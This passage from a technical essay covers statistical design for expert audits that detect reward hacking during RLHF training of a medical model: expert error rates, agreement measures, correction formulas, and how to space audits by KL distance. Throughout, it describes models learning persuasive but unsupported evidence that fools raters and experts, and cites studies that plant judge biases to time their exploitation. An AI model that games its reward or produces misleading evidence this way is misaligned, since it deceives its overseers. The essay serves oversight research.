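If experts make mistakes at a constant rate, the audit's figures shift slightly and the audit needs more labels. If experts make more mistakes as the model's evidence becomes more persuasive, the problem is much worse, because those mistakes can hide a fall in support no matter how many answers the experts check. Auditors therefore need to keep the experts' error rates steady and detect when they change.

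### Constant error rates

An expert's *sensitivity* is the share of supported answers that the expert passes, and their *specificity* is the share of unsupported answers that they catch. "Supported" here means that careful specialists would reach that verdict after reading everything and discussing it. If the true share of supported answers is $S$, the sensitivity is $q_1$ and the specificity is $q_0$, then the share that experts pass is

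$$p=q_1S+(1-q_0)(1-S)$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same formula for automated judges. Suppose the invented medical model's experts have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. They pass 0.95 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 71% of answers. This is close to the true 70% because the experts wrongly reject 3.5% of all answers and wrongly pass 4.5%, so the mistakes nearly cancel. The observed gap between approval and support is 9 points instead of 10.

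Differences in support suffer more. If the error rates stay constant, subtracting the formula at one checkpoint from the formula at another gives

$$p_2-p_1=(q_1+q_0-1)(S_2-S_1)$$

The factor $q_1+q_0-1$, known as Youden's $J$, is 0.80 here, so a 5-point fall in support looks like a 4-point fall. The variance of the verdicts hardly changes, so detecting the fall takes about 1/0.80² = 1.56 times as many labels. With separate prompts, perfect experts would need to check about 1,370 answers per checkpoint to detect a fall from 70% to 65%, and these experts about 2,100.

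Expert mistakes affect the approval-support gap a little differently, because approval records the raters' judgments and so contains no expert error. If the gap widens only because approval rises, expert mistakes made at a constant rate don't shrink the increase. But they add disagreements between raters and experts, which makes any gap harder to detect. Showing that the invented model has a gap at all would take about 215 answers instead of 150.

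The effect of expert mistakes on the observed unsupported-approval rate depends on which answers the experts get wrong. If they make mistakes equally often on approved and rejected answers, the observed rate is 20% instead of 18.75%. But the experts may mainly miss the unsupported answers that also persuaded the raters. If every unsupported answer they passed was one the raters had approved, the observed rate would be 17.2%.

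### When the evidence persuades the experts too

Suppose training makes the invented model's unsupported answers more convincing. True support falls from 70% to 65%, and the experts' specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The experts now pass 0.95 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 70.5% of answers. The pass rate in the audit therefore falls by only half a point, while true support falls by 5 points.

| Checkpoint | True support | Specificity | Observed support |
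|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70% | 0.85 | 71.0% |
| Later, same error rates | 65% | 0.85 | 67.0% |
| Later, more persuasive evidence | 65% | 0.75 | 70.5% |
| Later, still more persuasive evidence | 65% | 0.73 | 71.2% |

More labels don't correct this bias. With about 130,000 answers per checkpoint, the audit could reliably detect the half-point fall, but that is still only a tenth of the real fall. In the last row, support seems to have risen.

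The size of this drop in specificity is an assumption. The nearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose time-limited evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Specialists with the full sources should do much better, and that training set-up was flawed. But there seems to be no direct measurement of how specialists' specificity changes during a training run, so auditors shouldn't assume that it stays constant.

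### How well experts agree about support

Auditors can't observe specificity directly, but they can have several experts judge the same answers. Experts seem to agree more easily about whether a passage supports a statement than about whether the statement is true. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), the largest medical study of this kind, 18 medical experts judged whether retrieved passages supported the statements that a correct answer needed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.757 on 1,280 pairs of passages and statements with two labels each. It was 0.512 when they judged whether statements were factually correct, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to differences in the clinicians' knowledge and experience.

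How much experts agree depends on the material they judge. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians judged whether cited observations supported 300 claims, and their kappa was 0.87. Some of these observations were as simple as a kidney-function threshold for a drug, which is much easier to check than a trial report. In *VetScore* (2026), three people, including at least one practising vet, judged each claim about animal health against excerpts from its sources, and their alpha was 0.623. The instructions also allowed them to accept claims that could "be reasonably inferred" from the source, which leaves more room for judgment.

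These figures give a rough idea of error rates. If two experts have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, their expected kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{J^2\,S(1-S)}{p(1-p)}$$

The invented experts' error rates are plausible for specialists because they would give a kappa of 0.65, between the VetScore and Kim results. But if experts all tend to mistake the same unsupported answers for supported ones, they will agree more often than this formula predicts, and a high kappa will make them look more accurate than they are.

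*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) reports that annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The annotators, who were trained but not specialists, judged whether a source fully supported a model's output, and pairs of them agreed 88–92% of the time. Two of the researchers also judged 50 outputs from each of two tasks and settled on a consensus, which the annotators matched 86% of the time on summaries and 78% on conversational answers. The annotators tended to be more lenient. For example, they accepted a passage about "Mayer" as evidence for a claim about John Mayer, where the researchers thought the passage left the identity unclear. The samples were small, and the researchers' stricter reading isn't obviously right in every case, but raters can agree often because they share a lenient standard.

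Measured agreement also depends on how the second person gives a verdict. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), specialists from 32 fields judged answers to questions they had written. The researchers then rechecked answers to 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering. For most kinds of label, they agreed with the specialists more than 85% of the time. However, they were recording whether they agreed with an existing label, which probably produces more agreement than judging the answer afresh.

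A single agreement statistic can mislead in either direction. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) had three legal analysts judge whether cited cases supported the claims in legal documents. All three agreed on 8 of 10 citations from legal briefs, yet Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was −0.07, or worse than chance. This can happen when nearly all verdicts are the same, because the agreement expected by chance is then very high. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem, was 0.85.

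But AC1 can be high even when agreement is poor on the answers that matter most, the unsupported ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared three automated verifiers on 300 citations, most of which they judged supported. AC1 between pairs of verifiers was 0.78–0.91, but agreement on which citations were unsupported was only 0.27–0.30. An audit should therefore report agreement separately for each verdict. Two of the invented experts would agree on 86% of answers overall. When one passed an answer, the other would also pass it 90% of the time, but when one found an answer unsupported, the other would agree only 75% of the time.

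### Keeping the error rates steady

Experts shouldn't know which checkpoint produced an answer. If they expect later checkpoints to be better, or to be more deceptive, their verdicts may drift towards that expectation. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes a procedure that an audit can copy. The researchers converted every model's output to plain text, replaced the models' names with codes, and randomised the order for each case. Two physicians from the relevant specialty then scored the outputs without seeing each other's scores. Experts may still recognise later checkpoints by their longer answers or characteristic phrases. At the end, auditors can ask the experts to guess which checkpoint produced each answer, and treat the results with more caution if the guesses are much better than chance.

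Experts should not see the raters' approval verdict or the reward score either. If experts adopted the raters' verdict on a tenth of answers, every gap would shrink by a tenth, because those answers could no longer count as disagreements. The assessors in the study by Thakur and colleagues probably copied some of GPT-4o's labels when they could see them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in its labelling form, which displayed the automated judge's verdict.

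Experts' judgments may also change with practice or discussion. In internal checks by Rashkin and colleagues' annotation team, the quality of judgments on summaries rose from 67% in the first batch to 100% in the fourth, though the first figure comes from only a handful of judgments. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts' agreement on factual precision rose from 64% to 72% after they discussed their earlier disagreements. If experts changed in this way between two audits, the results could make it look as if the model had changed. Experts should therefore do their practice rounds before the first audit and use the same written rules throughout.

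To detect any remaining drift, auditors can mix answers from the starting model into every later batch and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. This control set has to be fairly large. If the invented experts' mistakes on repeated answers are independent, 100 answers would give 80% power to detect a drift of about 11 points in their pass rate, and detecting a 5-point drift with the same power would take about 450. If the comparison can wait, a cheaper option is to save the answers from both checkpoints and have the experts judge them together in random order, so that any drift affects both equally.

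Neither method would detect the fall in specificity from 0.85 to 0.75, because the experts in that example haven't changed and would judge the old answers as before. They make more mistakes only because the new unsupported answers are harder to catch.

Planted errors give a more direct check. Verma corrupted real legal citations by substituting another case or changing only the page number. An audit could similarly take supported answers from the latest checkpoint, keep the model's prose, and replace the source with one that doesn't establish the claim. The share of planted errors that experts catch estimates their specificity.

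The planted errors must not be too easy to detect. Fourteen language-model set-ups in Verma's study caught 93–100% of substitutions from an unrelated case but only 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions. Experts' specificity could therefore be far higher on obvious planted errors than on the model's own errors. Even difficult planted errors may be difficult in a different way from the model's, because training may have selected evidence for its power to persuade. The labels on planted errors can also be wrong, since the substituted page may happen to support the claim. Verma's analysts matched the expected labels between 70% and 96% of the time, depending on the analyst and the collection. Each figure is based on about 23 citations, so the lowest is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 84%.

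Experts also need the full sources and no tight time limit. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of passages. Assessors also sometimes rated a claim as fully supported when the passage didn't mention it, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. Asking experts to mark the sentences that establish each answer would make both mistakes less likely. Marking sentences takes longer, though, and an audit that requires it at one checkpoint should require it at all of them.

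### When is a second opinion worth the cost?

Auditors can spend an expert's time on a second verdict for one answer or a first verdict for another. For precision alone, the new answer is nearly always better. Let $B$ be the variance that comes from differences between answers, and $W$ the variance between experts who judge the same answer. With $n$ answers and $m$ independent verdicts on each, the variance of the observed support rate is

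$$\frac{B+W/m}{n}$$

Second verdicts reduce only $W$, whereas new answers reduce the effect of both. Let $c$ be the cost of a second verdict divided by the cost of a first verdict on a new answer. Since kappa is approximately $B/(B+W)$, giving every answer a second verdict improves precision for the same budget only if

$$c<\frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

With a kappa of 0.65, a second verdict on the same answer is worth getting only if it costs less than 21% as much as a first verdict on a new answer. It usually costs about the same, because the second specialist has to read the same sources from the beginning.

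Second opinions can reduce bias, which auditing more answers can't do. Suppose two of the invented experts judge every answer and a third settles disagreements. If they make mistakes independently, sensitivity rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.94. This takes an average of 2.14 verdicts per answer, and detecting a given change in support takes about 57% more verdicts in total than using one expert per answer. If each expert's specificity drops to 0.75 while true support falls by 5 points, measured support falls from 71.3% to 70.0% with this procedure, compared with half a point with single experts. If the same evidence misleads all three experts, the procedure offers no improvement.

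A reasonable compromise is to get one expert verdict on most answers and a second on a random subset from every checkpoint, perhaps 100 answers. If the experts disagreed on 14 of those, the true disagreement rate could be from about 9% to 22%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a serious problem but not a small change. Auditors should calculate agreement from the original verdicts, before any discussion, and record which answers remain contested, because some disagreements are legitimate differences of judgment that a forced verdict would hide.

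The answers chosen for a second look have to be a random subset. Rechecking only approved answers that an expert found unsupported, because they make the model look bad, would bias the audit. In the invented audit, these are 16% of all answers, with 12.75% truly unsupported and 3.25% expert mistakes. A perfect recheck would remove those mistakes but reduce the observed gap from 9 points to 5.75, further from the true gap of 10. Unsupported answers that the experts had wrongly passed would never be rechecked. Thakur and colleagues rechecked only the 537 cases where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. That shows which was more often right when they disagreed, but not how often both made the same mistake.

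### Correcting for known error rates

If auditors know the experts' sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the formula for the observed support rate to recover the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat S=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

In the invented audit, $\hat p$ is 71% and the corrected estimate is (0.71 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80 = 70%. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 0.80 makes the standard error 1.25 times as large, so the audit needs more labels to reach the same precision.

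The experts' error rates are estimates. If experts catch 17 of 20 planted errors, their specificity could be anywhere from 64% to 95%, and the corrected support rate from 59% to 73%. If they catch 170 of 200, the range for the corrected support rate narrows to 68–72%. Both support-rate ranges ignore uncertainty about sensitivity, which auditors need to estimate from answers known to be supported. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive method for building this set of known answers, which shortens the final interval.

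With too few known answers, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch in which an automated check flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction couldn't recover any of them. In an audit, the corrected support rate can also exceed 100%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, this happens whenever the observed rate is above 95%.

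More seriously, the correction works only if the measured error rates still apply. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of review comments with known labels to correct an automated classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Its intervals include the uncertainty in the measured error rates, as an audit's should, but they assume that the rates are the same for all pairs. If the invented audit applied the first checkpoint's error rates to the later one, it would estimate support at (0.705 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80 = 69.4%. True support is 65%, so the correction would recover almost none of the missing fall in support.

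Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two language models on biology questions, where one was truly 4.8 points better. An automated judge was much less reliable on the better model's answers. Its raw verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed most of this bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge's $J$ was only about 0.09 for the better model, so a competent expert should never produce such extreme results, but the direction of the problem would be the same.

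It is safer to send a random sample from each checkpoint to a panel of specialists who read the sources at length and settle their disagreements. The auditors can use the panel's verdicts to correct those of single experts, as prediction-powered inference uses expert verdicts to correct an automated judge. Fiedler found this kind of correction the most reliable when error rates differed between models, though it overstated the difference on the biology questions. The correction needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and fresh panel verdicts reflect any change the latest checkpoint's answers cause in the experts' accuracy.

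Panels are expensive, however. If single experts judge 300 answers from the invented model's first checkpoint and a panel also judges 100 of them, the standard error of the support estimate is 3.4 points, compared with 4.6 from the panel's verdicts alone. Even with unlimited single verdicts, detecting the hidden fall from 70% to 65% would take about 560 panel verdicts per checkpoint if the checkpoints use separate prompts. A developer who can't afford that many should report the uncertainty about the experts' specificity alongside the sampling error. At the later checkpoint, for example, an observed rate of 70.5% would mean 69.4% true support if specificity were still 0.85, but 65% if it had fallen to 0.75.

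## How far apart should the audited checkpoints be?

Audited checkpoints should be spaced about evenly in the square root of KL distance, which may not mean evenly in training steps. For a fixed number of expert labels, a few large audits detect slow growth in the approval-support gap sooner, while many small audits detect a large, sudden jump sooner. A developer who saves many more checkpoints than the experts first audit can run the large audits and still find where a jump happened by having the experts audit more of the saved checkpoints later.

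### Why steps are a poor ruler

A training step is one update to the model, and how much it changes the model depends on the algorithm, the reward and the settings. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images, rewarding it for one exact refusal phrase. Of the three algorithms they compared, RLOO reached a high reward first, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. An audit of all three at the same step would have compared models at different stages of learning to exploit the same reward.

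Even with one algorithm, the number of training steps does not always track how far the model has moved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no KL penalty, and levelled off when they applied a strong one. Two late checkpoints from a run with a strong penalty can therefore be nearly the same model, in which case the second audit mostly repeats the first.

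The best argument for KL distance comes from the same experiments. With every penalty tested, answer quality depended only on how far the model had moved in KL distance. A penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early, though according to the paper this result may be sensitive to the experimental settings.

KL distance isn't comparable across methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, which gives a KL distance of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A change of style can also add distance without making the answers better or worse, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little distance. Auditors should therefore record the average reward score as well as the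 KL distance at each checkpoint, and neither takes any expert time to measure.

### Quality rises, peaks and falls

The standard curves for quality against KL distance date from 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and tracked the large one's score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and quality measured as the gain over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

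$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

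Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| Method | $d$ at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL distance at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | 4 times the peak's |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | 7.4 times the peak's |

The reinforcement-learning curve is flat near its peak. If $x$ is $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the model keeps a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the best gain. At twice the peak's KL distance, it loses about 8% of that gain. Any checkpoint between about half and 1.75 times the peak's KL distance is within 5% of the best. A developer who only wants a good checkpoint therefore doesn't need closely spaced audits. Such audits couldn't locate the exact peak either, because the differences near it are too small for experts to detect.

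The reward score kept rising after the peak, roughly in proportion to $d$. The difference between reward score and quality therefore grew a little faster than $d$, so audits should be evenly spaced in $d$. If a developer expects a run to end at a KL distance of 25 and plans five audits, they should fall at distances of about 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The early audits matter because output can shift towards high reward scores within a KL distance of 1 or 2. In a run without a KL penalty, $d$ grows in proportion to steps, so this schedule places audits at equal intervals of steps.

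It is less clear how far these curves apply to an expert support audit. The large reward model stood in for the raters, so its score corresponds to approval. The curves describe how approval falls behind the reward score, and the paper explicitly leaves out the further difference between what raters choose and what people want. The approval-support gap is a difference of that second kind, and there seems to be no published curve for it. It may well follow a similar shape, since training also selects for whatever persuades raters. Without a published curve, though, evenly spaced audits are a sensible default and not a derived optimum.

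*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2022 curves to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well too, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Runs that allowed the model to move far from its starting point did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL distance rose. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the real peaks could have been somewhat earlier or later.

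The other extension is a September 2026 revision that brings in the amount of preference data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL distance allowed. The idea behind the first term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected best of that many random draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of $\log M$. Beyond a KL distance of about $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to use. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%.

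More ratings therefore increase the useful KL distance only slightly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.7, and ten times as many add 2.3, so a developer who has just doubled the rating data shouldn't postpone the first audit by much. The formula can't determine when that audit should happen, because Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model rather than training one. They also again used a large reward model in place of people.

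### How soon the scores diverge

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to a continuous audit of a medical model. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using gpt-4o-mini to score each answer against a written rubric and supply the reward. Every 20 steps, two AI judges graded the model's answers to 1,000 other medical prompts. One was gpt-4o-mini again, and the other was the stronger claude-sonnet-4-6, which cost about 20 times as much.

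Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen about 22 points by step 600.

Yang and colleagues don't assume the stronger judge is correct. They argue that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, but couldn't make it bend downwards while the other curve rises. This argument doesn't rule out errors that change as the model changes. Nearly every setting also had only one training run.

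In the medical run, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, only 3 points below its peak. If the scores were shares of yes/no expert verdicts, detecting that fall would take about 3,600 labels at each of two checkpoints with separate prompts. Detecting growth from 29 to 44 points in the difference between the judges would take about 200. An audit would therefore probably detect the growing gap between the two sets of verdicts long before it could show that quality had started to fall.

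Finding a checkpoint near the peak can raise the score substantially. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. On the science questions, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. But the ordinary run had scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint. That score is likely somewhat too high because it is the highest of 30 noisy scores, but chance can't account for most of the 17-point difference between it and the ordinary run's average over steps 400 to 600.

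Divergence can also start much earlier or later than step 200. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, added known biases to an AI judge, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise. This let the researchers measure when the model began to exploit a bias. They dated the onset to the step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the behaviour it rewarded was common among top-scoring answers. In the six runs that met both conditions, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

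The timing of onset depended on whether the planted behaviour went together with good answers at the beginning. In the first 60 steps of the run with the latest onset, the odds that an answer contained the behaviour were about half as high among good answers as among poor ones. In the two runs where those odds were slightly higher among good answers, onset came at steps 68 and 116. This is probably because training for quality also makes whatever accompanies it more common. Six runs are too few for a forecasting rule, but an auditor could make a similar check in the first audit. If answers with many citations are more often supported at the start, the model will probably learn to add citations early, and the next audit should come soon enough to check whether the extra citations support anything.

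### Sudden changes

Several audits have a chance to detect a slow divergence, but a sudden jump may happen entirely between two audits. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the classic evidence for jumps. It tested reinforcement-learning agents with nine flawed rewards in simulated traffic, epidemic control, glucose control and a video game. With four of the rewards, performance on the true objective dropped sharply once the agent's neural network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the cars' average speed, while the true goal included short journeys. Smaller networks learned to let a car merge smoothly onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which left its passengers stuck but kept the other cars moving fast.

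These transitions appeared between separate agents of different sizes, not within one training run. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in only one environment, the video game, where true performance first rose with the reward and then fell. They warn that visible trends give little notice of a transition. That warning is reasonable for audits too, but the experiments don't show how often such transitions occur within a single run.

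The planted biases give more direct evidence. In five of the six runs, use of the planted behaviour rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was a bias towards a rigid answer format, which was difficult for the model to produce. The researchers dated each onset using 12 combinations of thresholds. In the sharpest run, all 12 dates fell within 4 steps of each other, while in the run with the format bias they were spread over 142 steps. A planner who assumes that biases always grow slowly, or that they always jump, will therefore sometimes be wrong.

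### Many small audits or a few large ones

Suppose the developer of the invented medical model plans to train for 400 steps and can afford 3,000 expert labels, plus a baseline audit of the starting model of the same size as each later audit. For simplicity, $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps. The auditors compare each later audit separately with the baseline, using separate prompts. Each verdict pair has the variance of 0.19 from the original table, so an audit of $n$ answers can detect a change of $2.80\sqrt{2\times0.19/n}$ with 80% power.

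The table compares four ways to allocate the labels. In the slow case, the gap grows by one point every 20 steps from the start, and the table gives the first audit with at least 80% power to detect the growth. In the sudden case, the gap jumps by 20 points at step 90.

| Audits after the baseline | Minimum detectable change | Finds slow growth | Finds the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 audits of 150, every 20 steps | 14 points | step 280 | step 100 |
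| 10 audits of 300, every 40 steps | 10 points | step 200 | step 120 |
| 5 audits of 600, every 80 steps | 7 points | step 160 | step 160 |
| 2 audits of 1,500, every 200 steps | 4.5 points | step 200 | step 200 |

The five large audits detect slow growth 120 steps earlier than the small ones, but they detect the jump 60 steps later. Two audits do worse than five in both cases because their extra precision doesn't make up for the longer wait between them.

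The small audits do somewhat better than the table suggests, because each is another chance to raise an alarm. In the slow case, at least one of the first eight small audits would raise an alarm by step 160 a little under 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for the first two large audits. But some of those early alarms would be due to chance, and if the gap never grew, twenty comparisons would produce more false alarms than five. Pooling the evidence from several small audits would recover some of the statistical power lost by testing each one separately.

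The advantage of small audits also depends on the size of the jump. If the gap jumped by only 10 points at step 90, the small audit at step 100 would have a 51% chance of detecting it, while the large audit at step 160 would have a 98% chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps the small audits more than the large ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the small audits' minimum detectable change falls to 10 points, and they detect slow growth at step 200. The large audits can then detect a change of 5 points, but still not until step 160.

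For slow growth, the best interval has a simple formula. If the developer can afford $\rho$ labels per step and audits every $h$ steps, each audit has $\rho h$ answers. With a gap that grows by $g$ per step from an unknown starting point, the average delay is the time the gap takes to become detectable plus half an interval of waiting:

$$\frac{2.80}{g}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\rho h}}+\frac{h}{2}$$

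This is smallest when

$$h^{3/2}=\frac{2.80}{g}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\rho}}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 7.5 and $g$ is 0.0005, so the best interval is about 117 steps, with an average delay of 175. Intervals of 80 and 200 steps do almost as well, with delays of 181 and 189, but an interval of 20 gives 292. If the gap grew twice as fast, the best interval would be about 74 steps. Something like the five-audit plan is a good compromise for a developer who doesn't know how the gap will behave, because it is nearly optimal for slow growth and finds any large jump within 80 steps.

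### Going back to find the onset

When audits are large and widely spaced, the audit at step 160 may find a jump that wasn't there at step 80, leaving the developer unsure which checkpoints in between are safe to keep. Auditors can find out with a *coarse-to-fine search* if those checkpoints were saved.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an AI agent that searches training logs in this way. The agent compares answers from early and late checkpoints, hypothesizes what has changed, and writes code to measure it. It then repeatedly halves the range of steps in which the change must have begun, and checks high-reward answers near the suspected onset. It never sees the planted bias or the unbiased score. The best version detected all six cases, and its onset estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from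 the gradual format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of onsets that the different thresholds gave.

A simpler monitor checked 16 evenly spaced steps and missed three of the six cases entirely. The comparison with the agent doesn't isolate the effect of spacing, because the monitor also read only three examples per step, judged each step on its own and had no tools for counting. The agent worked on logs of completed runs and could read any number of answers for little money. Human experts can't, so halving is more valuable for them.

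In the invented example, suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and audits every 80. After the alarm at step 160, the experts audit step 120 and then step 100, and find that the gap is already wide at both, so the jump happened between steps 80 and 100. A 20-point change is large enough to detect with 150 answers per checkpoint. If the auditors call a gap "wide" when it has grown by more than 10 points, and the baseline also has 150 answers, they will misclassify each checkpoint about 2% of the time. The search uses 300 labels and dates the jump as precisely as the twenty small audits would.

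It doesn't make the alarm come any earlier. The developer has still trained for 70 steps after the jump and has to discard that work. This may be a good tradeoff if late detection only wastes computing time, but it is much less attractive if people are already using new checkpoints as training produces them.

Before starting the search, the auditors should recheck step 160 with fresh answers, because the alarm may be false or overstate the change. The search could also end at the wrong interval if the gap widened and then narrowed again, because halving is reliable only when the gap stays wide. When the gap grows slowly, there is no onset to find, and the experts can only estimate which checkpoint first exceeded a limit the developer chose in advance.

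At every saved checkpoint, the developer should also store the model's answers to a random set of prompts, together with the sources it retrieved. A medical model that searches the web may find different pages a month later, so its new answers would no longer represent what it did during training. Storing the answers and sources costs almost nothing compared with expert labels.

### Setting size and interval together

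Factories have faced the same choice for a century. A *control chart* records the results of regular samples from a production line, and a result too far from the normal level prompts a search for a fault. The factory must choose the sample size, the interval between samples and how far a result must be from normal to prompt a search. In 1956, the statistician A. J. Duncan proposed choosing all three at once to minimise the total cost per hour. Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, give a more general version of his model. Its costs are those of sampling, false alarms, repairs, and defective items produced before anyone notices the fault.

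Translated to an audit, the approximate solution for the interval is short. Let $C$ be the cost of one audit, including the cost of a false alarm multiplied by its probability. Let $\theta$ be the probability per step that the gap jumps, $L$ the loss for each step of training after an undetected jump, and $P$ the audit's power. On average a jump happens halfway between two audits, and it takes $1/P$ audits to detect, so it goes unnoticed for $h(1/P-1/2)$ steps. The cost per step is then

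$$\frac{C}{h}+\theta L h\left(\frac{1}{P}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the interval that minimises it is

$$h=\sqrt{\frac{C}{\theta L\,(1/P-1/2)}}$$

Substituting this interval back into the cost shows that the best audit size minimises $C(1/P-1/2)$, which contains neither $\theta$ nor $L$. When jumps are more frequent, audits should therefore be more frequent but no larger. Murthy and Rambabu found this pattern when they varied the inputs for an iron foundry. More frequent faults shortened the interval and left the sample size unchanged, while larger faults reduced the sample size.

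Suppose that, for the invented model, the auditors expect one 20-point jump per 400 steps on average. Each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which leads to rechecks worth 300 expert labels, so false alarms add 15 labels per audit on average. Each step trained after a jump wastes computing time worth 10 labels. The best plan is then to audit about 75 answers every 70 steps, with 80% power at each audit. If the auditors want to catch 10-point jumps, the best plan is about 250 answers every 110 steps. If each step after a jump wasted computing time worth 40 labels instead of 10, the interval between audits would halve and the number of answers per audit would stay the same.

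The plan for 20-point jumps uses about 430 labels over the whole run, plus the baseline. A budget of 3,000 labels makes sense only if smaller or slower changes also matter, or if undetected jumps do much more harm than assumed here. Doing this calculation at least makes the developer state which of these reasons applies.

The best design can cost substantially less than a customary one. For one product in the foundry study, the usual rule was to sample 30 castings every hour and search for faults when a result was more than 3 standard errors from normal. The best design sampled 28 castings every 1.33 hours with a limit of 2.14 standard errors, and it reduced the expected cost by 14%. For a second product, the best design sampled 32 castings every 0.39 hours and reduced the cost by 34%. In both cases the main changes were to the interval and the limit, and the sample size hardly changed. Errors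 in the estimated costs also had fairly little effect on the optimum, which helps auditors who can only guess at theirs.

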